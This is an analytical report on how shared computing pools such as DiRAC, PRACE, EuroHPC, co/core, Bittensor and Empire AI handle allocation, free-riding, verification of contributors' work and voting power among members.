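DiRAC tries to stop projects from holding time they do not need. Its credits expire every quarter, and a project's past use affects its priority. DiRAC also reviews small allocations when use falls below 50% and large ones when it falls below 80%. IRIS, which allocates computing for Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council, considers past underuse and overuse when it decides a project's next allocation.

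These rules give projects a reason to request less than they might need. Suppose a large project expects to need between 60,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. If it requests 100,000, it may use only 60% and face a review. If it requests 75,000, it will use at least 80% and avoid a review, though it may run short.

Expiry also prevents a rush at the end of the year. If every project saved half of its credits in each of the first three quarters, members would start the fourth with credits for two and a half times the machine time available.

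But expiry gives projects a reason to use up their credits on work of little value. Suppose a large project has used 60,000 of its 100,000 hours with two weeks left in the quarter. It will lose any hours it doesn't use, and it must use another 20,000 to avoid a review. It could do so by running low-value jobs or, if DiRAC counts reserved hours as use, by reserving GPUs and leaving them idle. Either would delay other members' jobs. Zachariadis and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but the incentive is strong enough that DiRAC should check for a surge of jobs that use their GPUs poorly at the end of each quarter.

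By Ostrom's principles, the British services do better on sanctions than on monitoring. A review followed by a lower priority or a smaller allocation is a graduated response, and the review lets a project explain, for example, that its data arrived late. Letting credits expire is cruder because it penalises careless and unlucky projects alike. IRIS may also penalise a project long after the conduct, since its allocation cycle takes months. Monitoring is weaker because the facilities' records rarely cover useful work.

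Zachariadis and colleagues propose comparing what every project requested with what it consumed, and using the result to adjust its later priority. They want light penalties with a right of appeal, rewards for accurate forecasts, and a grace period for newcomers. A pool could also let projects return unused hours without penalty if they do so early enough for someone else to use them. This would remove much of the reason to use up credits at the end of a quarter.

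### PRACE's generous start

A pool can punish a member for breaking a promise to contribute, but some pools ask most members for very little. The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) began this way in 2010, with 21 members, each representing a country. France, Germany, Italy and Spain hosted its supercomputers. According to CoPoRI (2013), the record of a workshop on funding research facilities, each host committed €100 million over five years to buy and run machines. The other members paid an annual fee.

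Researchers paid nothing for machine time, and PRACE's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists scientific excellence as the only criterion for awarding it. A strong proposal from a country that paid only the fee could therefore beat a weaker one from a country that had supplied a machine. Members that paid only the fee were free-riding within the agreed rules. This fits Olson's prediction that the largest members of a group will bear most of the cost.

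The hosts seem to have provided the computing time they promised. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) values it at €400 million, exactly the amount they had committed, though such a round figure may simply repeat the commitment. The hosts probably gave up less than that, because they fitted their contributions into national plans for buying supercomputers and might have bought many of the same machines without PRACE.

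The difficulty came when the machines needed replacing, every three to five years. The European Commission reports that capacity was plentiful in 2012, after several countries had bought top machines, but short in 2016 and 2017, when those machines were obsolete and further investment had lapsed. It also reports that the hosts hesitated to buy machines jointly. They could have been tired of paying for others, but poor coordination explains the hesitation equally well, because each country bought machines on its own timetable and mainly for its own scientists.

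Pressure for a different arrangement also came from outside the group of hosts. A UK government report urged Britain, a member but not a host, to help PRACE move to an "equitable contribution model". In 2015, PRACE started a project partly meant to manage its infrastructure's move away from relying on four hosts.

### Only contributors may apply

The members approved a second phase, PRACE 2, in March 2017. Machine time remained free and reviewers still judged proposals on scientific excellence, but lead researchers now had to come from a country that had joined the program. CINECA's *PRACE2* (2017), an announcement from the Italian host, explains that these researchers could invite scientists from other countries onto their projects. A round of awards that insideHPC (2017) reported in October applied the new rule and also gave out time left over from the first phase.

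PRACE had made access to its largest machines a club good. It checked how much an applicant's country had paid before reviewers saw the proposal, so they did not have to consider it. PRACE's *Members* lists five hosts, now including Switzerland, and 15 other countries that contributed to the second phase. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Israel, Luxembourg and Turkey were members of PRACE but are in neither group. Exclusion gave countries a reason to pay, but some evidently thought the price was too high or had other ways to get machine time.

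PRACE's voting rules also protected the hosts. According to PRACE's *Organisation*, the members' council used different voting rules for different types of decision before 2023.

| Decision | Vote required |
|---|---|
| Purely scientific questions | A majority |
| Providing and using money or computing resources | A qualified majority based on contributions |
| Most other matters | A majority of members and a majority by contribution |
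| Changes to the association's founding contract | Unanimity |

If every member had had one vote on every decision, the 20 members without a machine in the pool could have outvoted the five hosts and claimed more time on the hosts' supercomputers. Weighting votes by contribution prevented this and gave countries considering hosting some assurance that they would keep a say over their machines.

PRACE 2 had solved the problem of who could apply, but it still depended on countries renewing their offers of machine time and could not oblige anyone to buy new machines. Bogaerts (2024) explains in *PRACE's shift to a user-centric association* that the program ended on March 31, 2023, after several extensions, and that no national capacity remained for PRACE to allocate. By then it had given more than 32.5 billion processor-core hours to 947 projects. EuroHPC had taken over as the main provider,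 and PRACE became an association for users and computing centers.

### Quotas and pledges

PRACE's separate exchange for smaller national machines, the Distributed European Computing Initiative (DECI), limited free-riding without banning it. Barth reports in *PRACE Change of Pace* that DECI typically made 15% to 30% of its capacity available to projects from countries that contributed none. This left room for excellent researchers from countries with little computing, and contributors knew roughly how much they were giving away. DECI supported 728 projects in 28 countries before it closed in 2022.

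An exchange like this needs reliable accounts. In *Second Annual Report of WP2*, Fagerholm and Kennedy (2013) proposed that DECI compare the hours each site had committed with the hours researchers used there, to show whether countries were getting a *juste retour*, or fair return, on their contributions. At the time, staff compiled such reports by hand from several places. The proposed system would also have compared each site's first offer with its final commitment, showing which members had reduced their offers before the projects began.

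The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid depends on similar comparisons, which its common benchmark makes possible. It relies mainly on published accounts and reputation to hold institutions to their pledges. Reputation probably matters more among physicists who will work on the same experiments for many years than among strangers in a volunteer network.

Published records can fail to reveal a free-rider if they show only whether members met their pledges. Suppose institution A accounts for 10% of a grid's use, pledges 2% of the grid's capacity and delivers 2.1%. Institution B also accounts for 10% of use, but pledges 12% and delivers 11%. B supplies about five times as much as A, even though only A met its pledge. A pool that relies on reputation should therefore publish each member's use next to its contribution, as well as whether it met its pledge.

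### When it makes sense to tolerate free-riders

A large contributor first has to decide whether the pool is worth joining despite the free-riders. Suppose four hosts each put in 100 hours of machine time, and non-contributors use 15% of the total, the bottom of DECI's range. That leaves 85 hours for each host. A host gains from the pool if an hour there is worth at least 18% more to it than an hour on its own machine (100 ÷ 85 ≈ 1.18). If non-contributors use 30%, an hour in the pool has to be worth 43% more.

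Pooled hours can be worth more because members get access to different types of machine and can use each other's idle time. Switzerland became a host partly to get this access. Thomas Schulthess, director of the Swiss national supercomputing center, told the center's news service that hosting would raise its international profile and guarantee Swiss researchers access to other leading types of computer (CSCS, 2017).

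But a pool open only to hosts would offer the same variety of machines without giving any time away, so hosts need another reason to admit non-hosts. There are several plausible ones.

Guests take almost nothing from contributors if they use hours that would otherwise go unused. A host can arrange this with a low-priority queue like Empire AI's free one. The case for admitting guests is much weaker on a cluster with a long queue, where every hour a guest uses delays a contributor.

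A free-rider may also become a contributor later. Switzerland belonged to PRACE from the beginning but did not become a host until the second phase, when it brought one of Europe's most powerful machines. If the founders had admitted only countries that could supply a supercomputer in 2010, they might have lost that later contribution. One example is weak evidence that tolerating free-riders leads to more contributors, but it suggests giving new members a few years before demanding a full share.

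Outside funders may prefer a pool that serves many countries. According to Barth, the PRACE consortium had a budget of €30.1 million in 2022, and more than 85% of it came from the European Commission. The hosts would probably have had more trouble getting European money if most European researchers could not use the service.

Finally, a contributor may care more about the research than about who does it. The US Department of Energy opens its supercomputers to researchers worldwide through peer review. In 2015 it had 3,501 European users, about one for every seven American users. In 2016 it awarded time to 921 projects from European countries, while PRACE had never supported more than 60 projects in one of its twice-yearly rounds. These figures come from the European Commission, which was then arguing for more European supercomputers, and the project counts ignore size. Still, a rich contributor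 seems able to support many outside users if it wants the best proposals and would have built the machines anyway.

The guests bear a risk in return. The Commission worried that Europeans had no priority on American machines and depended on the host country's access policy. A host can stop tolerating guests at any time, and replacing a machine gives it a natural opportunity to do so. Guests who want more security can offer to share the cost. In 2016 the Commission offered to pay 35% of the cost of new supercomputers, and the participating hosts agreed to provide access in return.

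## Do member-owned and volunteer computing pools hold together?

PRACE's original hosts committed money for five years, but when members pool machines that stay in their own offices and laboratories, an owner can take one back in seconds. Borrowers have to cope with these interruptions, and owners need a reason to keep lending.

### When the owner wants the machine back

University campuses are an easy setting for such a pool because the lenders and borrowers are colleagues. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReclaimNet*, monitored 54 GPU nodes in four university buildings for two months and found average use below 35%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GPUnion*, found average use of 34% on a campus network with 22 informally shared GPUs. They installed software that shows which GPUs are idle and sends jobs to them, and after six weeks average use had reached 67%. Demand may also have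 changed during those weeks, but probably not enough to explain the doubling.

GPUnion gives each owner a "kill switch" to stop guests' jobs, refuse new ones or disconnect the machine without asking anyone. If the owner gives notice, the software saves a checkpoint and restarts the job on another machine. If the owner disconnects without notice, the scheduler waits until the machine has missed three status signals in a row, then restarts the job elsewhere from its last checkpoint. The borrower loses any work done since that checkpoint.

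Li and colleagues simulated machine departures for a week, with 20 training jobs on two volunteered machines. When the owner gave notice, 94% of jobs moved off the machine in time. Jobs that were interrupted two to four times took only 3% to 7% longer to train.

A job that saves checkpoints often loses little when an owner reclaims the machine, but saving takes time and network capacity. Jia and colleagues express the total cost per hour of running as:

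λ × Δt ÷ 2 + C ÷ (B × Δt)

Δt is the time between checkpoints, λ is how often owners reclaim the machine without notice, C is the size of a checkpoint and B is how fast the machine can save it. The first term is the expected loss of work, since owners reclaim the machine, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The second is the time spent saving checkpoints. Their sum is lowest when Δt = √(2C ÷ (λ × B)).

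If a checkpoint takes 30 seconds to save and the owner reclaims the machine without notice once every four hours on average, the job should save about every 15 minutes. If reclaims become six times as frequent, it should save about every 6 minutes.

Jia and colleagues found that owners gave no notice in 42% of departures. These sudden reclaims were up to six times as common around lunch and in the early evening as in quiet hours. The campus network was also slowest at those times, so checkpoints took longest to save when sudden reclaims were most common. Even with notice, a large job may not have time to save its work. The biggest checkpoints were 48 gigabytes, which take more than six minutes to send over an ordinary campus connection, and some owners gave only seconds of warning.

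Jia and colleagues cut lost work by 66%, compared with a Slurm queue that saved every ten minutes, by adjusting when checkpoints were saved and choosing stable machines nearby. Machines left the pool 847 times during the experiment, and the researchers triggered 426 of those departures themselves. The other 421 amount to about one per machine every eight days, so these owners seldom took their machines back.

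Both teams showed that borrowers can tolerate owners who come and go, but neither tested why an owner would keep lending for years. Li and colleagues leave incentives to future work, and Jia and colleagues assume owners are trustworthy.

### A cooperative that lasted 52 years

GAD eG, a German cooperative, ran data centers for cooperative banks from 1963 to 2015, according to Platform.coop's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers*. Heineberg's study of GAD's corporate history reports that by 2010 the cooperative described itself as serving about 450 banks. *Cooperative Data Centers* (Merk, 2026) uses GAD to explain why members join such a cooperative and stay, citing greater efficiency, shared risk, legal or financial benefits, and confidence in their cooperative culture.

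GAD's members probably also stayed because leaving was difficult, whereas a laboratory that lends GPUs can withdraw them in an afternoon. The members' accounts ran on GAD's software. When more than 400 banks later had to change systems, the move was due to take nearly four years, with months of preparation for each group of banks.

Even so, GAD's members eventually gave up the cooperative form. GAD began merger talks in 2006 with Fiducia, a stock company that served cooperative banks in southern and eastern Germany. The talks broke down several times, once two months after the competition authority had approved the merger. In 2014 GAD's members, Fiducia's shareholders and both supervisory boards agreed to merge, and the two firms became a single stock company in 2015. Heineberg identifies cost savings as a main aim.

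In *Innovationsschub für die genossenschaftliche Banken-IT*, Bruns (2015), the merged company's chief executive, expected to save about €125 million a year once all the banks used one system, or roughly €114,000 for each of its 1,100 or so banks. Because the banks still owned the company, Bruns promised to return the savings to them through lower costs. GAD is a weak example of investors taking over a cooperative, since its customers kept ownership under a different legal form. The benefits took time, and in 2018 the group's profit fell from €31.1 million to €6.5 million, partly because it was compensating banks that had switched systems.

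Merk argues that rising costs and a consolidating market can push cooperatives to demutualize, or convert into another form of business, usually one owned by investors. A cooperative raises money mainly from its members and its own surplus. Suppose 20 laboratories own a cluster that will cost $4 million to replace, or $200,000 each, and the new machines will last five years. A laboratory whose funding ends in two years would pay for five years of use and get two, unless it could sell its share at a fair price. It has good reason to vote against the purchase or leave, and if it leaves, the others have to pay more. A company could instead sell shares to outsiders who don't need computing, though they would expect a profit.

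The experience of farming cooperatives in the United States and Canada supports this explanation with some qualifications. Fulton and Hueth (2009), in *Cooperative Conversions, Failures and Restructurings*, found that a lack of capital influenced the form cooperatives chose, but blamed some conversions on poor management, which can ruin any kind of business. In their case studies, some members also wanted to reduce their risk or cash in on the value their cooperative had built up. Co-operatives and Mutuals Canada, summarizing a study it commissioned, warns that a small group with narrow interests may also make the decision to convert.

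A public grant can cover the first large investment, but a grant for the first machines does not pay for their replacements. Terras (2025) recommends the cooperative form for AI tools that began with public money, based on READ-COOP, a European cooperative whose software transcribes historical handwriting. Terras acknowledges that READ-COOP's success may be an outlier.

### Credits and receipts in co/core

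GAD's members were banks that knew one another, but co/core asks people to run AI models for strangers, so it needs a record of who has done work for whom. Belshaw's *An AI (compute) cooperative* quotes its basic rule, "one unit in, one unit out". A job of 100,000 tokens lowers the requester's balance by 100,000 and raises the machine owner's by the same amount, less the 5% for the common account.

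Graze borrowed this arrangement from two mutual-credit systems, WIR and Sardex. WIR is a Swiss bank founded as a cooperative in 1934, and Sardex is a business network that began in Sardinia. Members of a mutual-credit system trade without cash. A purchase lowers the buyer's balance and raises the seller's by the same amount, so all balances sum to zero, as they do under LendRecoup. co/core departs from this by giving each newcomer a million tokens. A hundred new members would hold 100 million tokens' worth of claims on one another's machines before anyone had done any work.

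co/core took its monthly dividend from the Rochdale shop, which divided its surplus in proportion to what each customer had bought. Graze's launch post gives no formula for dividing the tokens. A dividend in proportion to use would work like a small discount. If every user gets the same amount, it moves tokens from heavy users to light ones.

After each job, the requester and the machine's owner both sign a public receipt that leaves out the prompt and the answer. The receipts use AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky. Anyone can start another exchange that reads the same receipts but sets its own prices and membership rules. Unhappy members could then switch exchanges and keep a record of their contributions, though the new exchange would not have to honor their old tokens.

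co/core was tiny at launch. Its page on the product-announcement site Product Hunt had 32 followers, a measure of interest more than membership. Graze gave no figure for members or machines. It said it would look for signs such as daily use for many days in a row and machines that stay connected. The idea has a local history too, since Silicon Florist recalls that a project called CPUsage tried something similar in Portland in 2011. Bell, in *The logical destination of LLMs*, expects such networks to remain small and attract mainly technology enthusiasts, because the economics don't work for anyone else.

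### How strangers can enforce reciprocity

File-sharing networks faced the same problem two decades earlier. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, which users download from one another. Under a rule called tit-for-tat, each user's software sends pieces mainly to the few users currently sending it data fastest, and reviews that list every few seconds. Someone who sends nothing soon drops off everyone's list, without the need for a central ledger.

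A newcomer has no pieces to offer, so the software also sends data to one user picked at random, even if that user has sent nothing back. Free-riders can exploit this. In 2006, researchers in Zurich built BitThief, a program that connected to as many users as possible and downloaded whole files without uploading anything.

Tit-for-tat also requires both sides to want something at the same moment. Two people downloading the same film do, but two laboratories with busy weeks at different times do not. OurGrid, a Brazilian system for sharing idle computers between laboratories, therefore used a longer memory, which its designers called a network of favors. Each laboratory keeps its own balance for every other one:

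balance of B at A = the larger of 0 and (work B has done for A − work A has done for B)

Suppose B has done 10 hours of work for A and received 4, so its balance at A is 6. C has received 8 hours and done nothing, but balances can't fall below 0, so its balance is 0. If B and C both want A's machines, B goes first. C gains nothing by coming back under a new name, because a new name also starts at 0. But a newcomer has the same balance as a cheat, and both can use only the machines that nobody with a higher balance wants. When many machines are idle, free-riders can do well with little harm to the others.

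Favors in this system are not transferable. If B lends to A in the spring and needs C's machines in the autumn, C has no reason to put B first. A common currency such as co/core's tokens solves this problem but makes false identities more profitable. Suppose one person opens ten co/core accounts and receives a million tokens for each. Nine of the accounts spend all their tokens on jobs sent to the tenth account's computer, which may not run them. After the 5% deduction, the tenth account has 9.55 million tokens to spend on other people's machines. If every active user gets the same dividend, the person can also collect it ten times.

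One person can join a pool under many false identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. John Douceur, who described it in 2002, argued that a network without a trusted authority to check identities can almost never rule it out. A pool can reduce the reward for such an attack by giving newcomers very little until they have done some work, but this makes the pool less attractive to people who have no machine to lend.

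### Checking that a machine ran the right model

Even a contributor with a single, genuine identity has a reason to cheat. Smaller models need less computing, so someone credited with running a large one may substitute a small one. The member who requested the job may not notice the switch from the answer.

The simplest check on contributors is to rerun some of their jobs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that the contributor and a trusted machine start from the same random seed. When the trusted machine repeats the job, it should produce almost the same tokens, with small differences because chips round numbers differently. This adds no work for the contributor, but the pool needs a trusted machine that can run the model.

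Random checks catch frequent cheating much more easily than occasional cheating. If a check always detects a fake job, 30 random checks will miss every fake about 4% of the time when a contributor fakes 10% of its jobs, and 74% of the time when it fakes 1%.

A penalty can deter occasional cheating too. If the pool checks one job in a hundred and faking a job saves the contributor 1 token, a cheating contributor gains 99 tokens, on average, for each time it is caught, so the penalty has to exceed 99 tokens. Recent earnings can serve as collateral, as in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, but newcomers have no earnings to lose. The pool could check them more often or hold back their first payments.

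*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that takes less compute and identifies the model without repeating anyone's job. A checker sends short questions, records how often the model gives each one-token answer, and compares the pattern with that of a trusted copy. The test uses at most a few hundred tokens. It works best against contributors who don't know they are being tested. A contributor who recognizes the questions can send them to the right model and run everything else on a cheaper one, so the checker has to keep changing the questions.

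Other methods require the contributor to supply evidence with each answer. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the machine produces a tag that no longer matches if anyone tampers with the computation. For LLaMA2, producing the tag added 0.97% to the running time and checking it added 0.12%, without a second run of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary processor, even if the model's weights are secret. The proof would show that the contributor has a record of the right computation, but not which machine did it. A contributor could therefore pass a private prompt to someone else and still deliver a valid proof.

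The last approach relies on a protected part of the contributor's processor that the contributor cannot alter. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), this part checks the results from an ordinary GPU before the computation continues. The method does not address the privacy of the user's data.

co/core is trying to protect privacy as well. On Product Hunt's *co/core* page, a developer explains that it runs on Apple computers, whose security chip can attest to the state of the machine, and that the owner should not be able to see the prompts. This makes the cooperative dependent on Apple's hardware, which is awkward for a project that wants to be free of any single institution. Graze acknowledges that a much larger network would face "profound (likely hardware) security problems" that its experiment cannot solve.

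### Who earns the tokens in Bittensor?

Unlike co/core, Bittensor pays contributors in TAO, a cryptocurrency they can sell. It is divided into many markets, called subnets, each for a particular kind of AI work. Miners do the work and validators score it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes rules that give miners and validators 41% each of new TAO and the subnet's creator 18%.

In Bittensor, validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, the TAO that they and their backers have locked up. A false identity with no stake therefore has no influence, which gives the network some protection against Sybil attacks. But anyone who can buy enough TAO can influence the scores.

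Lui and Sun analyzed records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. Stake was extremely concentrated.

| In the median subnet | All wallets | Validators only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stake held by the top 1% | 90% | 66% |
| Share of rewards received by the top 1% | 24% | 69% |

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51% of the stake. Their owners could control the scores if they worked together. Rewards also followed stake more closely than quality. The correlation between validators' stake and their rewards was 0.80 to 0.95 (1 would mean they rose exactly in step). For miners, the correlation between rewards and a score for the trustworthiness of their work was only 0.10 to 0.30.

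The validator figures measure control better than the miner figures, because miners don't set the scores. But the validator figures may still be misleading. One person can own several wallets, which would hide some concentration, while a validator's stake may belong partly to many small backers. The totals also seem to include wallets that had stopped taking part, which would enlarge the top 1% and exaggerate its share.

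Proof of Talk, a conference organizer, raises two other points in Bittensor's defense. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which builds a competing kind of product, and their data end just before a major rule change. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received. Since then, each subnet has had its own token, and the change was meant to let the market decide instead, according to FalconX's *State of Bittensor*. But large holders can still move the price of a small subnet's token. Grayscale, an asset manager that wants to list a Bittensor fund, warned that the new system "may concentrate influence among a small number of large TAO-holders".

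Defenders also point to what the network has produced. Evan Malanga, an executive at a company that invests in Bittensor's growth, discussed its results on the *Fintech Blueprint* podcast, including a 72-billion-parameter model and a coding agent. These results are evidence that token payments can attract useful work from strangers, but we can learn little from them about who controls the network.

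Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap raised the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets, so the network would again need a way to identify accounts that belong to the same person.

BlockEden.xyz (2026), which sells blockchain services, argues that Bittensor's governance gives its founding team too much control. After a dispute in April 2026, co-founder Jacob Steeves announced plans to tie subnet ownership to locked-up tokens, which would make it less dependent on any one party, including himself.

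## Can the largest contributors take control of a pool?

Wealthy token holders can buy influence in Bittensor. In a consortium of universities or states, members can agree on fixed shares of machine time, but whoever controls the consortium can change those shares. A pool is captured when one member, funder or supplier controls its decisions for its own ends. For example, a member has captured the pool if it can impose the purchase of a different chip on members who would lose by it, but has only influence if it must persuade them.

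### Five routes to control

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | One member can pass or block decisions | Large token holders influence scores in Bittensor |
| Threat to leave | One member can withdraw money or machines that the others cannot replace | PRACE had no machine time to allocate once its hosts stopped offering it |
| Site and staff | The host's employees run the queue and keep the usage records | A change in Slurm's weights can reverse the order of two jobs |
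| Gifts with conditions | A donor pays only for work it favors | Companies reserve some of their credits in the American research resource for chosen subjects |
| One supplier | The pool cannot expand without one company's chips | Both of Empire AI's clusters use Nvidia GPUs |

A large contributor can get its way by threatening to leave, even if every member has one vote. Suppose members A, B, C and D own 50, 20, 15 and 15 GPUs, and D wants to train a model that needs 60 at once. If A leaves, the other three have only 50 GPUs between them, so D cannot train its model. A can still run any job that fits on its own 50. A can therefore demand priority in return for staying, unless it also has jobs that need the others' machines.

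A chip supplier has no vote in a pool but still has power over it, because researchers who have written software for one company's chips have to adapt and test it again before they can switch. The supplier can raise its prices until switching would be cheaper than staying, or serve larger customers first. A pool has more bargaining power than a single laboratory because it places larger orders, but it is still a small customer compared with a big cloud company.

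### What a vote is worth

Pools have three common ways to count votes. Cooperatives usually give each member one vote. Other pools give votes in proportion to contributions, which protects the largest contributors. Some require a double majority, meaning both a majority of members and a majority by contribution, as PRACE did for most decisions.

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed counting how often each member's support decides the outcome. His method lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal, then counts the combinations that would fail if a given member withdrew its support. That member's Banzhaf index is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

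Suppose A, B, C and D have 50, 20, 15 and 15 votes and a proposal needs 51. A can pass it with any one, any two or all three of the others, which makes seven winning combinations. B, C and D have only 50 votes between them, so A is essential to all seven. Each of the others is essential only once, when it is A's sole partner. Members are therefore essential ten times in total, and by this measure A has 70% of the voting power and the others have 10% each, even though B contributes a third more than C or D.

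If a proposal also needs the support of three of the four members, A can no longer pass it with a single partner. Four winning combinations remain. A is essential to all of them, so it can still block any proposal. Each of the other members is essential to two, and A's power falls to 40%.

A cap on votes, by contrast, can let the other members act without A. Suppose no member may cast more than 40 votes, and the pool divides A's other ten equally among B, C and D. The three then have 60 votes between them.

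| Rule | A's voting power | Power of each other member | Can A block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, three needed | 25% | 25% | No |
| Votes by contribution, 51 needed | 70% | 10% | Yes |
| Same, plus three of the four members | 40% | 20% | Yes |
| Votes by contribution, capped at 40, 51 needed | 50% | 16.7% | No |

The cap removes A's veto and the double majority does not, even though A's index is higher under the cap. A pool that wants to avoid deadlock should therefore not choose its rule by the index alone. The index also treats all combinations as equally likely. If C and D always vote with A because they rent space in its data center, A has more power than any row of the table shows.

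### EuroHPC's divided powers

EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, uses different voting rules for different decisions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) gives the European Commission, which represents the EU, half of the votes on EuroHPC's governing board and requires it to cast them as a block. The participating states hold the other half. EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists 39 participating states, including non-EU countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

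| Decision | Support needed in addition to the Commission's |
|---|---|
| General administration, including access rules for the EU's share of machine time | Half of the participating states, with one vote each |
| Plans for buying supercomputers, and the choice of hosts | 55% of the EU member states taking part, with 65% of their population |
| Calls for tenders, choice of bids, and the sale or transfer of a supercomputer | Half of the votes of the states that pay for it, in proportion to their contributions |

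The Commission can block any of these decisions but cannot make one alone. Large countries have the most protection when the board chooses hosts. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the EU's population, so they can block a choice that all the others support.

The rule for individual machines can leave small contributors with no power. The regulation requires 75% of all votes for a decision, and the Commission holds half. Suppose three states pay for the rest of a supercomputer and hold 30%, 12% and 8% of the votes. The Commission and the largest state have 80% and can pass any decision together. The Commission and the two smaller states have only 70%. The smaller states' votes can never change the result, even though they paid for a fifth of the machine.

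A state without any real voting power can still get machine time for its money, provided that it settles its share before it pays. The EU pays up to half of the total cost of the largest supercomputers, and up to 35% for mid-sized ones, and receives access in proportion. The remaining time goes to the host country or to the group of states that jointly pay for the machine, and a group decides for itself how to divide its time.

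Several other rules limit what one party can do with its money. The regulation made the EU's contribution, originally up to €3.08 billion, conditional on the states at least matching it. If they pay late or too little, the Commission may suspend, reduce or end its funding, or start to wind up the partnership. This is a stronger remedy than PRACE had when its hosts hesitated to replace their machines, but a cut in EU money would also hurt states that had paid in full. The board can respond more precisely by expelling a member that breaks its obligations.

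Each state can also veto the use of its own contribution for applicants based in its territory. This lets a government keep its grants in line with national priorities without blocking other states' grants. But the best-ranked proposal may lose its national funding for reasons unrelated to quality.

To spread the sites across countries, the regulation bars a country that hosts a large or mid-sized supercomputer from competing to host the next generation until at least five years after the country was selected. The wait is two years for quantum computers. Without this rule, countries with the best buildings and most experienced staff would have an advantage in every competition, and each win would increase that advantage. The Joint Undertaking, EuroHPC's legal body, owns the largest machines, and hosts must submit audited records of who used them.

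The Commission has more influence over who serves as executive director than its half of the votes alone would give it. It draws up the list of candidates, and the states can reject everyone on the list but cannot choose anyone else. The board may dismiss the director only if the Commission proposes it. If the post is vacant, the Commission can appoint one of its own officials as interim director.

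Board members do not control the regulation. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) raised the maximum EU contribution to €4.12 billion and kept the matching condition. It also removed a sentence requiring the machines' use to focus on civilian applications. A pool's voting rules give little protection if the legislature that created the pool changes its purpose.

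### When private partners pay most of the cost

The 2026 amendment also created a legal basis for AI gigafactories, computing centers intended to train and run the largest AI models. Private consortia will build and operate them. The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match this. The consortium pays the rest of the investment and all operating costs.

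If the equipment costs €3 billion, the EU could pay up to €510 million. If the states paid the same amount, the public side would cover 34% of the cost and receive 34% of the machine time. The consortium would pay the remaining €1.98 billion and control the rest of the machine time. It would hold 66% of the votes if they were allocated by contribution, so the regulation reserves certain decisions for public authorities.

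Each gigafactory must have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the gigafactory. The consortium needs this body's approval before it changes the gigafactory's ultimate ownership, significantly changes the gigafactory's strategic purpose, or moves critical assets outside the EU. It also needs approval for agreements that give foreign entities access, if these might threaten EU interests. The Commission and the funding states can therefore block a takeover, but they have no similar power over prices or priorities for the consortium's two thirds of the machine time.

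The regulation allowed governments to contribute either by buying part of the equipment or by promising to buy machine time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the first call for bids, in July 2026, used the second option, purchases of machine time. This reduces the risk to taxpayers if construction fails, because governments pay only once the service exists. But they will not own any of the machines and will have less to bargain with when the purchase agreement ends.

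The largest customers could acquire more influence than the governments. According to Open Future, the call for gigafactory bids lets global cloud companies act as anchor customers, whose large early orders make a project financially viable. Services these customers provide to their own users may fall outside the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions. Bidders must plan how to reduce their dependence on a few large customers, but a company that buys half of the capacity in the first years could obtain favorable terms long before that dependence falls.

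The public commitments are also less firm than the headline figures. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) put the offer at €10 billion. Open Future reports €1 billion from the current EU budget and another €4 billion that depends on the next one. If the states match both amounts, the total is €10 billion. Even then, private investors would provide most of the money, because seven gigafactories at €4 billion to €5 billion each would cost €28 billion to €35 billion.

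The consortia will probably depend on American chips whoever wins the bids (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Members of the European Parliament asked for a duty to promote "diversity of suppliers at all levels of the stack" (European Parliament, 2025, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*), but Parliament had only an advisory role and the Council left this wording out. The adopted text favors a European supply chain "as far as possible" while still using the best components. It also lets the Joint Undertaking negotiate framework contracts for AI processors on behalf of several gigafactories. Joint orders could get better prices, but could also commit all the sites to the same supplier.

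### Who governs Empire AI?

New York gives Empire AI's universities equal allocations of machine time, although the consortium's funders contribute very unequal amounts. The state is by far the largest contributor. Central New York Business Journal reported in June 2025 that the consortium had more than $500 million in backing, including up to $340 million of state capital.

Empire AI has 14 voting directors and two advisory ones, a structure that the governor and legislature required. Its board list, Empire AI's *Governance*, shows how the voting seats divide:

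| Voting directors | Seats |
|---|---|
| Universities and medical schools | 9 |
| Tom Secunda, a donor and co-founder of Bloomberg, who chairs the board | 1 |
| NY Creates, a semiconductor research organization | 1 |
| Others from technology, investment and consulting | 3 |

If the board decides by simple majority, the nine academic directors can outvote the other five. Secunda's gifts do not give him enough votes to control the consortium, though a chair can influence what the board discusses. The Simons Foundation, which donated the first cluster, and NYSTAR, the state's office for science and technology, each have a non-voting observer.

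The academic seats are not quite evenly distributed. The State University of New York (SUNY) has one, and the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus, has another. The Rochester Institute of Technology has none on the list, though Empire AI mentioned it in the headline of its announcement of new directors. The Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's research arm, has no separate seat either. The institute may not have an equal allocation of machine time, since nine equal shares use up the estimated yearly supply.

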